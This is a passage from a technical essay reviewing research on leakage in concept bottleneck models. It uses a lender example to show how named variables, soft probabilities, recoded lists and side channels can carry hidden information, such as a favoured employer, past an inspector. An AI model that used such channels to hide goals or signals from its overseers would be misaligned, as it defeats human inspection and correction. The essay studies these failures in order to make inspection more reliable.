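A nuisance variable can occupy only the bits that the task doesn't use. Whether someone repays is a yes/no question, so $I(X;Y)$ is at most 1 bit. A list that carries 8 bits therefore has room for at least 7 bits of other information, about 24 times what it takes to identify the company's staff. All eight variables are in use, but most of the information they carry isn't about repayment. If such a list leaves out the employer, it does so because the first stage is truthful, and the capacity limit has little to do with it.

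The lender could tighten the limit until the right-hand side is close to zero, but the list would then contain little apart from the forecast. Kolchinsky and colleagues' copied label is the extreme case. It has no room for a nuisance, but an inspector can't learn from it how the predictor reached its answer. The reasons an inspector wants to read take up the same kind of spare capacity that could hold a hidden goal.

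### A readable code and its scrambled twin

The second lesson needs only a short proof. Let $Z' = g(Z)$, where $g$ is a one-to-one recoding, so that each value of $Z$ becomes a different value of $Z'$ and nothing is lost. Since $Z'$ is calculated from $Z$, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(X;Z') \le I(X;Z)$$

Since $Z$ can also be calculated from $Z'$, it gives

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Z')$$

The two must therefore be equal. The same argument with $Y$ in place of $X$ shows that $I(Z';Y) = I(Z;Y)$. Both terms of the information bottleneck objective are unchanged, so the objective is the same for both codes at any $\beta$. A hard cap also favors neither code, because $Z'$ takes the same number of values as $Z$.

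For example, a recoded list could leave "steady income" as it is but replace "low existing debt" with "yes" if the true answers about income and debt agree and "no" if they differ. The second stage can recover the true debt answer by comparing the two variables, so its forecasts needn't change. But an inspector who reads "low existing debt: yes" for an applicant without a steady income would wrongly conclude that the applicant's debts are low. There are about $10^{507}$ one-to-one ways to recode the list's 256 combinations of answers, and under a capacity limit they all score the same as the truthful list.

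Mutual information doesn't measure how easy a code is to use. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They recoded the top halves of handwritten digits with networks that were one-to-one by design, so every code kept all the information in the image. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit. It was right about 85% of the time when given the raw pixels. It did better with some of the codes, and considerably worse with others that had been deliberately trained to be hard to use. The paper compares the hard-to-use codes to a compressed image file, which preserves the whole picture in a form that is probably harder to classify than the pixels.

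Amjad and Geiger reach the same conclusion with small constructed examples. In one, two networks score identically on the information bottleneck objective, but only the first lets you read the answer by checking whether the output is above or below one half. The second network's outputs interleave the answers, so reading them takes a more complicated rule. Amjad and Geiger suggest remedies such as adding noise or building a simple decision rule into the training objective, but also that it may be better to train directly for the desired properties.

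Noise favours codes that survive small disturbances, and a simple decision rule favours codes that a simple machine can use, but neither favours codes that match English words. The objective used by Alemi and colleagues already includes noise, but its reference distribution is the same in every direction. If the network swapped the positions of income and debt in the code, or reversed "yes" and "no" throughout, its second stage could adapt and the loss would not change.

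### Selecting the readable code

Something other than the limit therefore has to connect the variables to their names. In a chain of thought, the natural-language prior that models acquire in pre-training does this. A list of named variables usually relies on labels instead. People record the true payment history of many applicants, and training penalises the first stage whenever its "no missed payments" variable differs from those records, so most scrambled codes would do very badly.

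Labels can also change what the penalty measures. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, combine labels with the ordinary penalty on information about the input, while Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

where $Z_j$ is one variable and $C_j$ is the true value of the fact it is named after. This counts only the bits that the variable carries about the input beyond its stated meaning.

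The two penalties rank the truthful variable and the mixed variable from the altered records in opposite order. A truthful "no missed payments" carries 1 bit about the application, while "no missed payments, or works for the company" carries 0.998 bits because its answers are slightly less evenly divided. The ordinary penalty is therefore very slightly lower for the mixed variable. The penalty that Almudévar and colleagues use is zero for the truthful variable and 0.14 bits for the mixed one.

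## Whether named variables carry only what their names say

Training on labels penalises a "no missed payments" variable for disagreeing with the true records, but does nothing to stop it from carrying other facts as well. *Leakage* is the information that an inspected variable carries beyond what its stated meaning accounts for. Any leakage violates the fourth premise, that each variable carries only its stated meaning. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers that nobody designed to conceal anything, so it shows the leakage that ordinary training produces.

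### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* is a network trained to predict human-named concepts first and then predict its answer from them, much like the lender's two-stage predictor. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described a simple way to turn an ordinary neural network into one, by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for units that disagree with their labels.

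They tried this on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other sorted photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

- **Independent.** The first stage learns to predict the concepts. The second stage learns to predict the answer from the true concepts that people recorded. The two stages meet only after training.
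- **Sequential.** The first stage learns in the same way. The second stage then learns from the first stage's predicted concepts instead of the true ones.
- **Joint.** Both stages learn together by minimising the error on the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts.

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the names matter. At zero, the model is an ordinary network whose variables have no assigned meaning. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the variables closest to their human meanings, but the second stage then receives noisy predictions of a kind it was not trained on. Joint training avoids that mismatch, and on the bird photographs it had the lowest error of the three methods, 19.9% against about 24% for the others.

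All three kinds of model predicted the bird attributes with about 97% accuracy. Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that the variables matched their names. They also tested this by replacing predicted values with true ones and checking whether the answers improved. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts this way cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint x-ray model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01, supplying the true concepts made its answers slightly worse, because its second stage had learned to rely on something other than the true values of concepts such as bone spurs.

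### What a probability has room for

The lender's variables hold only "yes" or "no", but a concept bottleneck model usually passes its second stage a number, such as a probability of 0.83 that the applicant has a steady income. An inspector reads 0.83 and 0.86 as the same answer, but the second stage can treat them quite differently if that lowers its error.

The branch manager's altered records, which list all the favoured company's staff as having repaid, show how much difference this makes. Suppose the lender trains both stages jointly on those records, with a single variable named "no missed payments".

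If the variable can hold only "yes" or "no", training could encode the employer in it by setting it to "yes" for all the company's staff. That lowers the loss on repayment by 0.072 bits per applicant, but it makes the variable wrong for 2.5% of applicants, which raises the loss on the concept by 0.145 bits. The truthful variable therefore gives a lower total loss if $\lambda$ is above about 0.5.

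If the variable holds a probability, the first stage might give 0.99 to applicants with a clean record and 0.01 to the rest. It could give 0.03 instead of 0.01 to the company's staff who have missed payments. The second stage can learn that 0.03 predicts repayment in the records, which lowers the loss on repayment by 0.076 bits. The loss on the concept rises by only 0.0007 bits, so the truthful variable now has the lower total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 100. An inspector who sees "no missed payments: 3%" will correctly conclude that the applicant has missed payments.

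### One variable doing the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested joint training by shrinking the bottleneck. They trained models on the knee x-ray task with only one of the ten concepts at a time. For comparison, they measured how well a second stage could do when given the true value of that concept. A model that used the concept as its name suggests shouldn't do much better than that second stage.

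| What the model used | Typical error with one concept | Typical error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The true concept | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one variable as with ten, whichever concept the variable was named after. Its single variable must have carried a good deal of information about the severity of the arthritis beyond the named concept. It could do so because it was a finely graded number, which can hold many bits, so even one variable had plenty of capacity.

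Margeloiu and colleagues also checked which concepts mattered most to each answer about birds. They compared the results with those from a second stage that used the true concepts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, sequential training scored 0.47 and joint training scored 0.24. Inspecting the joint model to find which concepts drove an answer would therefore often be misleading.

Finally, they mapped which parts of a photograph affected each variable. The "wing pattern" variable depended on the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This also happened with independent training. The maps are weaker evidence because, as they say, the mapping methods may not suit this kind of model.

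### Leakage without a reward for it

Those results suggested training the first stage without the final answer, so that training wouldn't favor encoding hints about it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this isn't enough to keep the hints out.

One experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. The model's first stage was trained on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always "no", so the true concepts carried no information. A second stage, trained to tell odd digits from even ones using the first stage's probabilities, should have done no better than the 50% accuracy of guessing, but it reached 69%.

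This leakage occurs because a classifier's probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary it has drawn between "4" and "not a 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so although both get low probabilities, the exact values differ. Those values reflect where each picture sits among the others, which helps predict whether the digit is odd. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same leakage even with meaningless concepts, which they made by drawing boundaries at random, and it grew with the number of concepts. How much leaks depends on the network's design and training.

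Something similar could easily happen to the lender. Suppose the favoured company pays its staff every four weeks, while most employers pay monthly. A first stage trained only on honest labels for "steady income" might be slightly less confident about the four-weekly pattern and give these applicants 0.91 instead of 0.97. The answer is still correct, but 0.91 also partly identifies the employer, and a second stage trained on the manager's records would learn to favour applicants with that score.

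In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers for each case and asked whether at least two were positive. Their model had variables for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. They scored it by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. Someone who knew only the first two signs could score at most 0.875, because in a quarter of such pairs those signs are no help in ranking the two cases. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because the two variables that were supposed to describe the first two numbers also encoded the sign of the third.

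A spare, unnamed variable added to hold the missing fact didn't reliably capture it, and sometimes held information about the first two numbers instead. Even when each of the three signs had its own variable, each variable still carried information about the other two signs. In another experiment, with digits, removing the correlations between concepts didn't stop leakage either, since uncorrelated variables can still share information.

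Rounding every value to "yes" or "no" removes most of the fine differences between values, but it also reduces accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded concepts can carry more information than expected.

### Measuring leakage

The early experiments detected leakage by finding models that did suspiciously well. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it directly. Their *concepts-task leakage* compares how much a predicted concept $\hat c_i$ reveals about the label $y$ with how much the true concept $c_i$ does:

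$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\left|\,I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y)\,\right|}{H(y)}$$

Dividing by the label's entropy puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's score is the average over its concepts. Their *interconcept leakage* does the same for pairs of concepts, subtracting the information that the true concepts carry about each other from the information that the predicted ones carry. For example, a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is often correlated with its stage (how far it has spread). If a variable named "grade" reveals more about stage than the true grade does, it has leaked.

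To check these scores, Parisini and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost when they received true concepts in place of their own. Across six sets of synthetic data, that loss correlated with concepts-task leakage at between 0.55 and 0.84, and with interconcept leakage at between 0.24 and 0.86. Both scores were close to zero for independently trained models with yes/no concepts, as they should be.

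A comparison by Parisini and colleagues shows that high accuracy does not guarantee that variables carry only what their names say. Two models identified every concept and label correctly in pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. They differed only in $\lambda$, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ did as well as a second stage trained on those concepts, but the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell 67 percentage points short.

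Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. When $\lambda$ was above about 10, training often emphasized the concepts so heavily that models learned the task badly. If the lender's training behaved similarly, a $\lambda$ of 100 would be too high to use, and the 3% signal would remain.

Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the second stage was too simple for the task. Designers often choose a second stage that just adds up weighted concepts, because people can read the weights. If the true rule is more complicated than that, training changes what the concepts encode to compensate. The lender could therefore make its variables less readable by choosing a simple second stage.

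Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Leakage is the number of bits of information about the label that the predicted concepts add to what all the true concepts already provide. It is estimated by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from both the true and predicted concepts, and taking the difference between their losses.

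Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial data with leakage built in at 30 known levels. The estimates rose and fell with the true amount in nearly all the set-ups, though a few were negative, which is impossible for an actual amount of information. Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200, and they suggest that a bottleneck with limited capacity may allow more leakage. If trained models behave the same way, shortening the list of concepts would make the named variables more likely to carry information their names don't describe.

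A third approach, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), ranks concepts by how closely their true values are associated with the label, starting with the least relevant. It then tests whether simple classifiers do better with the predicted values of those concepts than with the true ones. If the predicted values of a seemingly irrelevant concept are useful, they must carry information beyond the concept itself.

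### A low score for the wrong reason

All these measures are computed from the variables, so they are informative only if the answer depends on those variables. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by their body parts. The paper uses Parisini and colleagues' scores to measure the leakage of four designs.

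They also tested what the models relied on. They rounded each model's own answer about a concept to "yes" or "no" and fed it back in as though a person had supplied it. Rounding doesn't change whether the answer is yes or no, so if accuracy falls, the model must have been using something that its yes-or-no answers don't express.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy when given its own answers |
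|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers, and the probabilistic model represents it by a spread of possible values. Both can store far more information under each name than a yes/no answer needs. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models leak heavily whatever settings the designer chooses. The leakage scores in the table come from a single training run, so the small gap between these two designs is weak evidence that one leaks less than the other.

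The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. It switches to the concepts only when someone corrects one of them, and its accuracy then falls. A lender choosing by leakage score would pick this design and get a second stage that normally reads the original application and ignores the list. The design breaks the second premise, that everything affecting the output passes through the inspected variables.

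The ordinary model's score is misleading in the other direction. Its second stage learned from true yes/no concepts, and feeding back its own answers did not hurt its performance, so it did not use whatever leaked. Some of its score may not be leakage, because the formula takes the absolute difference and so counts a variable that reveals too little about the label the same as one that reveals too much. The pictures were too small for the first stage to detect whether a robot had knees, and it did no better than chance on that concept.

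Names are less reliable when people don't supply the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues used another AI model, which scores how well images match phrases, to label the concepts. Feeding back the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The effect was larger on real photographs of 25 bird species. When they replaced all the concepts that a model had learned from machine-made labels with the true ones, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5%, though they ran this test only once.

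### A floor and no ceiling

Almudévar and colleagues trace all this to the training objective. It requires each variable to contain enough information to recover its concept, but doesn't limit what else the variable can contain. They point out that, in the worst case, a variable could hold the entire input and still meet this requirement. The lender's "no missed payments" variable could contain the applicant's full bank statements, since anyone who has the statements can tell whether a payment was missed. They conclude that concept bottleneck models never had a true bottleneck.

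Their remedy, the *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model*, adds the ceiling. Its penalty on the extra bits, $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, has a simple form in practice. For a yes/no concept, the designer picks a target value of 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Training penalises the squared distance between the variable and the target for the true answer. Training also adds random noise to the variable, which blurs small differences. Two applicants with the same payment history should then get nearly the same value, wherever they work.

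To test this, they gave some facts about the images no variable and measured how much the bottleneck revealed about them. The table gives the share of uncertainty about an unnamed fact that the variables removed, beyond what the true concepts would remove. The last column is for the strongest penalty they tried.

| Images and unnamed facts | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model | Minimal version |
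|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, useful for the task | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D, useless for the task | 11.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D, useful for the task | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D, useless for the task | 42.7% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, useful | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Bird photographs, useful | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Animal photographs, useful | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

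The penalty removed all the leakage on MPI3D and Shapes3D, which are sets of controlled images of simple objects. On photographs of birds and animals, leakage was already low and fell by a third to a half. The penalty barely helped on CIFAR-10, a varied set of everyday photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard on varied data and suggest that it depends on how powerful the first stage is. A loan application is probably more like an everyday photograph than a controlled image of a single object.

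The variables still predicted their own concepts almost as well as before, losing at most half a percentage point, but answer accuracy fell more. On MPI3D, where the task was to name an object's shape, it dropped from 99.9% to 24.9%. The named concepts contained very little information about shape, so nearly all of the original model's success had come from unnamed information. The original model also predicted its concepts with 100% accuracy, so an inspector would have seen correct facts followed by a correct answer, with hardly any connection between them.

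Removing leakage also made corrections more reliable. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error because this removed unnamed information that the second stage relied on.

### Leakage that no label rewards

The Shapes3D results for useless facts are the most relevant to the lender. The task was again to name the object's shape, and the useless fact was the image's orientation. Orientation had no variable of its own and didn't help with the answer, yet the concept bottleneck model's variables removed a fifth of the uncertainty about it. Irrelevant facts, possibly including the favoured employer, can stay in the variables simply because they were in the input, unless something in training removes them.

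Measures that refer to the label can miss facts of this kind. One example is the yes/no variable that secretly means "no missed payments, or works for the company". An auditor who has the true payment histories could score the variable against those or against the manager's altered records.

| Measure | Altered records | True repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts-task leakage | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Makonnen and colleagues' measure | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
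| Almudévar and colleagues' penalty | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |

When the label is true repayment, Makonnen and colleagues' measure is exactly zero, because the employer has no bearing on who repays. Concepts-task leakage is above zero only because the mixed variable predicts repayment slightly worse than the truthful one, and a first stage that simply made errors could get the same score. Both measures work as intended, which is to detect information that helps predict the label, but a preference for one company's staff need not help predict it.

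The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so it can discourage the lender's variable from carrying information about the employer even if nobody has thought of employers. Checking whether it has worked is harder, because the percentages in Almudévar and colleagues' tests can be calculated only after someone names the unwanted fact. The mixed variable would remove half of the uncertainty about whether an applicant works for the company, but to measure this the lender would have to know which company to test for. Almudévar and colleagues suggest more general checks, such as how closely the variables as a whole resemble the concept labels, to help designers choose the strength of the penalty.

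None of these models needed a goal or the ability to plan for its variables to carry information beyond what their names say. Joint training rewarded this because the extra information reduced errors, and sequential training allowed it because a variable's probability can carry more information than its name suggests. An auditor who finds leakage therefore can't infer that the predictor is hiding something. But a predictor with a hidden goal wouldn't have to invent a code, because its second stage could learn to use differences that ordinary training had already left in the variables' values.

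Bengio and colleagues hope that statements will keep their meanings, and they have more grounds for this than a concept bottleneck model provides. In the image experiments, each name is tied to one column of labels, and a second stage trained jointly with the first can adapt to whatever the variable comes to mean. Bengio and colleagues' predictor would process the same words in many kinds of text, which should prevent large changes of meaning. It is less clear that this would prevent small ones, because a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.97 is compatible with nearly everything written about steady incomes.

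## What narrow bottlenecks cost in accuracy

A narrow bottleneck reduces accuracy partly by limiting how many different answers a predictor can give. Suppose a predictor has to identify birds in photographs, with 200 species equally common. If the bottleneck carries 4 bits, the second stage can receive only $2^4 = 16$ different messages. It makes one guess per message, so it can name at most 16 species. Those species appear in 8% of the photographs, which limits accuracy to 8% however good the two stages are. With 7 bits the limit is 64%. With 8 bits there are 256 possible messages, enough to name every species.

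### Why a readable list needs spare room

Naming one of 200 species takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. Koh and colleagues' bird models have 112 yes/no attributes, which can carry up to 112 bits, nearly 15 times as much. To leave no spare room for a hidden signal, a cap would have to be about 8 bits, barely enough to name the species.

Attributes that people have names for also use bits inefficiently. Eight of them could distinguish 200 species only if each split the species almost in half, independently of the others. An attribute that one species in ten has carries 0.47 bits, so identifying a species would take at least 17 such attributes, even if they were independent. A list that people can read is therefore longer than the task needs.

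### When the list leaves something out

A wide list can still lower accuracy if it omits something the task depends on, a problem researchers call *concept incompleteness*. Suppose only an applicant's payment record and time at the same address help predict repayment. As before, the payment record matches the outcome for 90% of applicants and time at the address for 70%. If the lender's list includes time at the address but not the payment record, no second stage can predict repayment correctly more than 70% of the time.

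Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this with a *completeness score*:

$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $C$ the true values of the named concepts, and $X$ the whole input. The score is the share of the input's information about the label that the named concepts provide. In the loan example, the address and payment record together provide 0.57 bits about repayment, assuming they are unrelated once the outcome is known. A list with only the address provides 0.12 bits and scores 0.21, while a list with only the payment record scores 0.92.

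*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) varied the number of concepts on CUB, the standard set of bird photographs. With fewer concepts, accuracy fell most in models that limit leakage, such as those whose two stages train independently. An independently trained model with 22 of the 112 concepts named the right species 47.6% of the time, while Koh and colleagues' independent model reached about 76% with all 112. The two models used different image networks, so the missing concepts may not explain the whole gap.

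Parisini and colleagues point out that concept embedding models, which store a list of numbers for each named concept, keep essentially the same accuracy on CUB when designers remove up to 90% of the concepts. This is good evidence that the models' accuracy doesn't depend much on the named concepts.

Removing concepts can also lower accuracy only slightly, because the remaining ones overlap with them. *CI-CBM* (2026) reports that a model using a random quarter of its concepts scored 65.5% on photographs of 100 kinds of object, compared with 68.8% for the full set. Selecting concepts carefully also helps preserve accuracy. The method in *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts where the narrower model's outputs still differ from those of an unrestricted model, and it matched the unrestricted model's accuracy on most datasets.

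### Yes-or-no answers and probabilities

Designers can keep the full list of concepts and still limit capacity by passing on only "yes" or "no" for each one. Researchers call these *hard* concepts and probabilities such as 0.83 *soft* concepts. Havasi and colleagues compared the two on the bird photographs. In the table, $\lambda$ is again the weight that joint training gives to the concepts.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
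|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The best soft model beat the ordinary hard one by about 3 percentage points. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, a soft model named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got the whole list right in only one in a thousand. The hard models had a more flexible second stage than the soft ones, which probably helps explain why they beat the independently trained soft model.

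Havasi and colleagues traced much of the hard model's shortfall to its first stage, which predicted each concept separately, so the stage could give some probability to impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. When they had it predict the concepts one after another, taking earlier answers into account, most of the shortfall disappeared, but training took about five times as long as for the soft models.

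Their hard models, however, draw 200 lists at random from the first stage's probabilities and average the results. Each list contains only yes/no answers, but an inspector who reads one of them hasn't seen everything behind the prediction.

### How much the bird concepts really support

A gap of 3 points probably understates how much accuracy a model would lose if its concept list described only what is visible in each photograph. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, based on the majority of annotators' answers for that species, so a bird whose legs are hidden is still labelled with a leg colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that each species' set of labels is unique. Even with hard concepts, a first stage can recognise the species by any means, look up that species'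 labels and score 100% on the concepts.

The species-wide labels matched an annotator's record of the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' records instead, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds, about half of what concept bottleneck models usually score. This figure isn't a strict ceiling, because only one person annotated each photograph and a network may detect things the annotator missed.

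Another experiment restricted what the first stage could see. When it could use the whole bird, a simple classifier identified the species from its concept scores 72% of the time. When each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, species accuracy fell to 43%. Some of that drop reflects less accurate concept scores, since concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. Most of it probably occurred because the scores carried fewer clues to the species that have little to do with the named attribute.

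The lender would make the same mistake if it labelled each applicant with the most common answers among people at the same employer. The eight variables could then match their labels perfectly and still identify the employer.

A model can stay accurate even when its concept names are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and still got over 85% accuracy on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Both stages of these models were linear, so together they were equivalent to a single linear step from image to answer. Making the first stage more complex made accuracy depend on the choice of concepts again.

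*Concept Flow Models* (2026) tries a structural remedy, splitting the decision into a tree with a small set of concepts at each branch. With random concepts, the tree did worse than an ordinary concept bottleneck model, as intended, but it still reached 75% accuracy on a task with ten possible answers, where guessing would give 10%.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm, but argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and people are reluctant to give up accuracy. A useful model therefore needs some way to carry task information that the list omits. He calls leakage *benign* if the representation of each concept divides into a part aligned with the concept and a leftover part, and two conditions hold:

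- **Sufficiency.** The leftover parts, $R$, contain all the information about the label that the input has and the named concepts lack, so $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$.
- **Localisation.** The information that a concept gives about the label stays in the part that changes when someone corrects the concept.

To encourage this, he adds a training term that penalises the model if its answer is wrong after all its predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones. He proves that under certain assumptions, minimising this penalty is the same as maximising $I(Y;R \mid C)$. The term doesn't directly enforce localisation, but he expects localisation to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where the correction supplies it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

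He tested this on the birds with 22 named concepts and 500 extra unnamed numbers. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for the independently trained model, and predicted the named concepts almost as well. Correcting concepts improved its answers. He also compared the five inputs that mattered most for each species in the two models, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points had 4.5 in common. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

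These results are strong evidence against the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less reassuring about hidden goals. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the worry that models may exploit misleading patterns in their data, but sets it aside as common to all neural networks. That worry is central for the lender. In the branch manager's altered records, knowing the employer adds about 0.08 bits of information about the label beyond what the payment record provides. The extra training term would reward the unnamed numbers for carrying that information. The "no missed payments" variable could then remain accurate, and an inspector who checked it would find nothing wrong.

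He also argues that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. An incomplete list does leave out things that affect the outcome. But if the model uses hard concepts and has no other route to the answer, the list still determines the prediction, though the prediction is less accurate.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested whether localisation and sufficiency make leakage safe in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that correcting a concept can still increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired.

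But the second stage may have learned to combine a wrong answer with an unnamed signal that compensates for the error. Suppose the lender's first stage often misreads nurses' shift pay and answers "no" under "steady income", while an unnamed signal causes the second stage to reverse that answer. If an inspector changes the "no" to "yes", the signal stays the same, so the second stage now treats the nurse as someone without a steady income.

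Espinosa Zarlenga's training term tests the model only after someone has corrected every concept, but an inspector with a hundred variables to check will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all the concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

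With an added penalty for any single correction that increases the error, the share of orders containing such a correction fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell by 93%. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%. Harmful corrections were common before the new penalty, but the increases they caused were small. They were more common when the named concepts left out more of what the task needed.

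If an inspector corrects a false value and the forecast gets worse, the variable may have been carrying a hidden signal, or the second stage may have adapted to the first stage's ordinary mistakes. This ambiguity makes the test a less reliable way to detect hidden signals.

### A penalty that improved accuracy

Limiting information doesn't always reduce accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions of their penalty on information about the input, using six families of concept model and three sets of photographs. On the bird photographs, both versions improved species accuracy for every type of model. The gains ranged from less than one percentage point to almost five, with one hard model rising from 64.4% to 69.1%. On the more varied photographs, a jointly trained soft model rose from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results on the animal photographs were mixed, and some models did slightly worse.

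Corrections also worked better. The jointly trained soft model's accuracy on the bird data, averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, rose from about 54% to 66%.

These findings are compatible with Espinosa Zarlenga's because the two studies removed different things. Galliamov and colleagues kept all 112 bird concepts and penalised surplus information about the photograph, while still rewarding the model for predicting the species. Espinosa Zarlenga removed 90 of the concepts, and with them information that the species label depended on. Removing surplus information may improve a model's accuracy, but removing information relevant to the label does not.

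A test by Galliamov and colleagues connects the two results. They removed the most predictive half of the concepts and measured leakage again. In the jointly trained soft model, the leakage score rose from 4.7 to 16.3 without the penalty and from 2.0 to 13.3 with it. The penalty lowered leakage with both the full and the reduced set of concepts, but removing concepts increased leakage by much more.

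It isn't clear that compression caused the gains. Raising the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.75 changed accuracy on the birds by only about half a point. The ordinary models sometimes carried less information about the photograph than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues think the ordinary models discarded useful details along with useless ones, while the penalised models compressed more selectively. The penalised models also added random noise to the concept values, which might have helped by itself.

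The penalty did not fully make up for what the named concepts lacked. The best penalised model identified 77.8% of the birds, while an unrestricted network identified 91.9%. The penalty also acts on an average, so these results don't show that a designer could impose a tight cap without losing accuracy.

### Side channels

When a list isn't accurate enough, designers often let the second stage see something besides the list. Tapli and colleagues write that earlier researchers added unnamed neurons to narrow the gap with unrestricted networks. Tapli's team prefers to train the concept model to imitate an unrestricted one. The 500 unnamed numbers in Espinosa Zarlenga's model are a side channel of this kind. At 16 bits each, they could carry 8,000 bits per photograph, more than 350 times as much as 22 yes/no answers.

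A side channel violates the second premise, that everything affecting the output passes through the inspected variables. If the lender's second stage also received even one unnamed yes/no variable, that variable could identify the favoured company's staff. The forecast could then favour the company even if all eight named variables were accurate, independent of the employer and limited to one bit each.

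Models also sometimes use side channels they don't need. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) trained several designs to add two handwritten digits. The named concepts were the digits, so they determined the sum. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel, because nothing in their training favoured using the named concepts.

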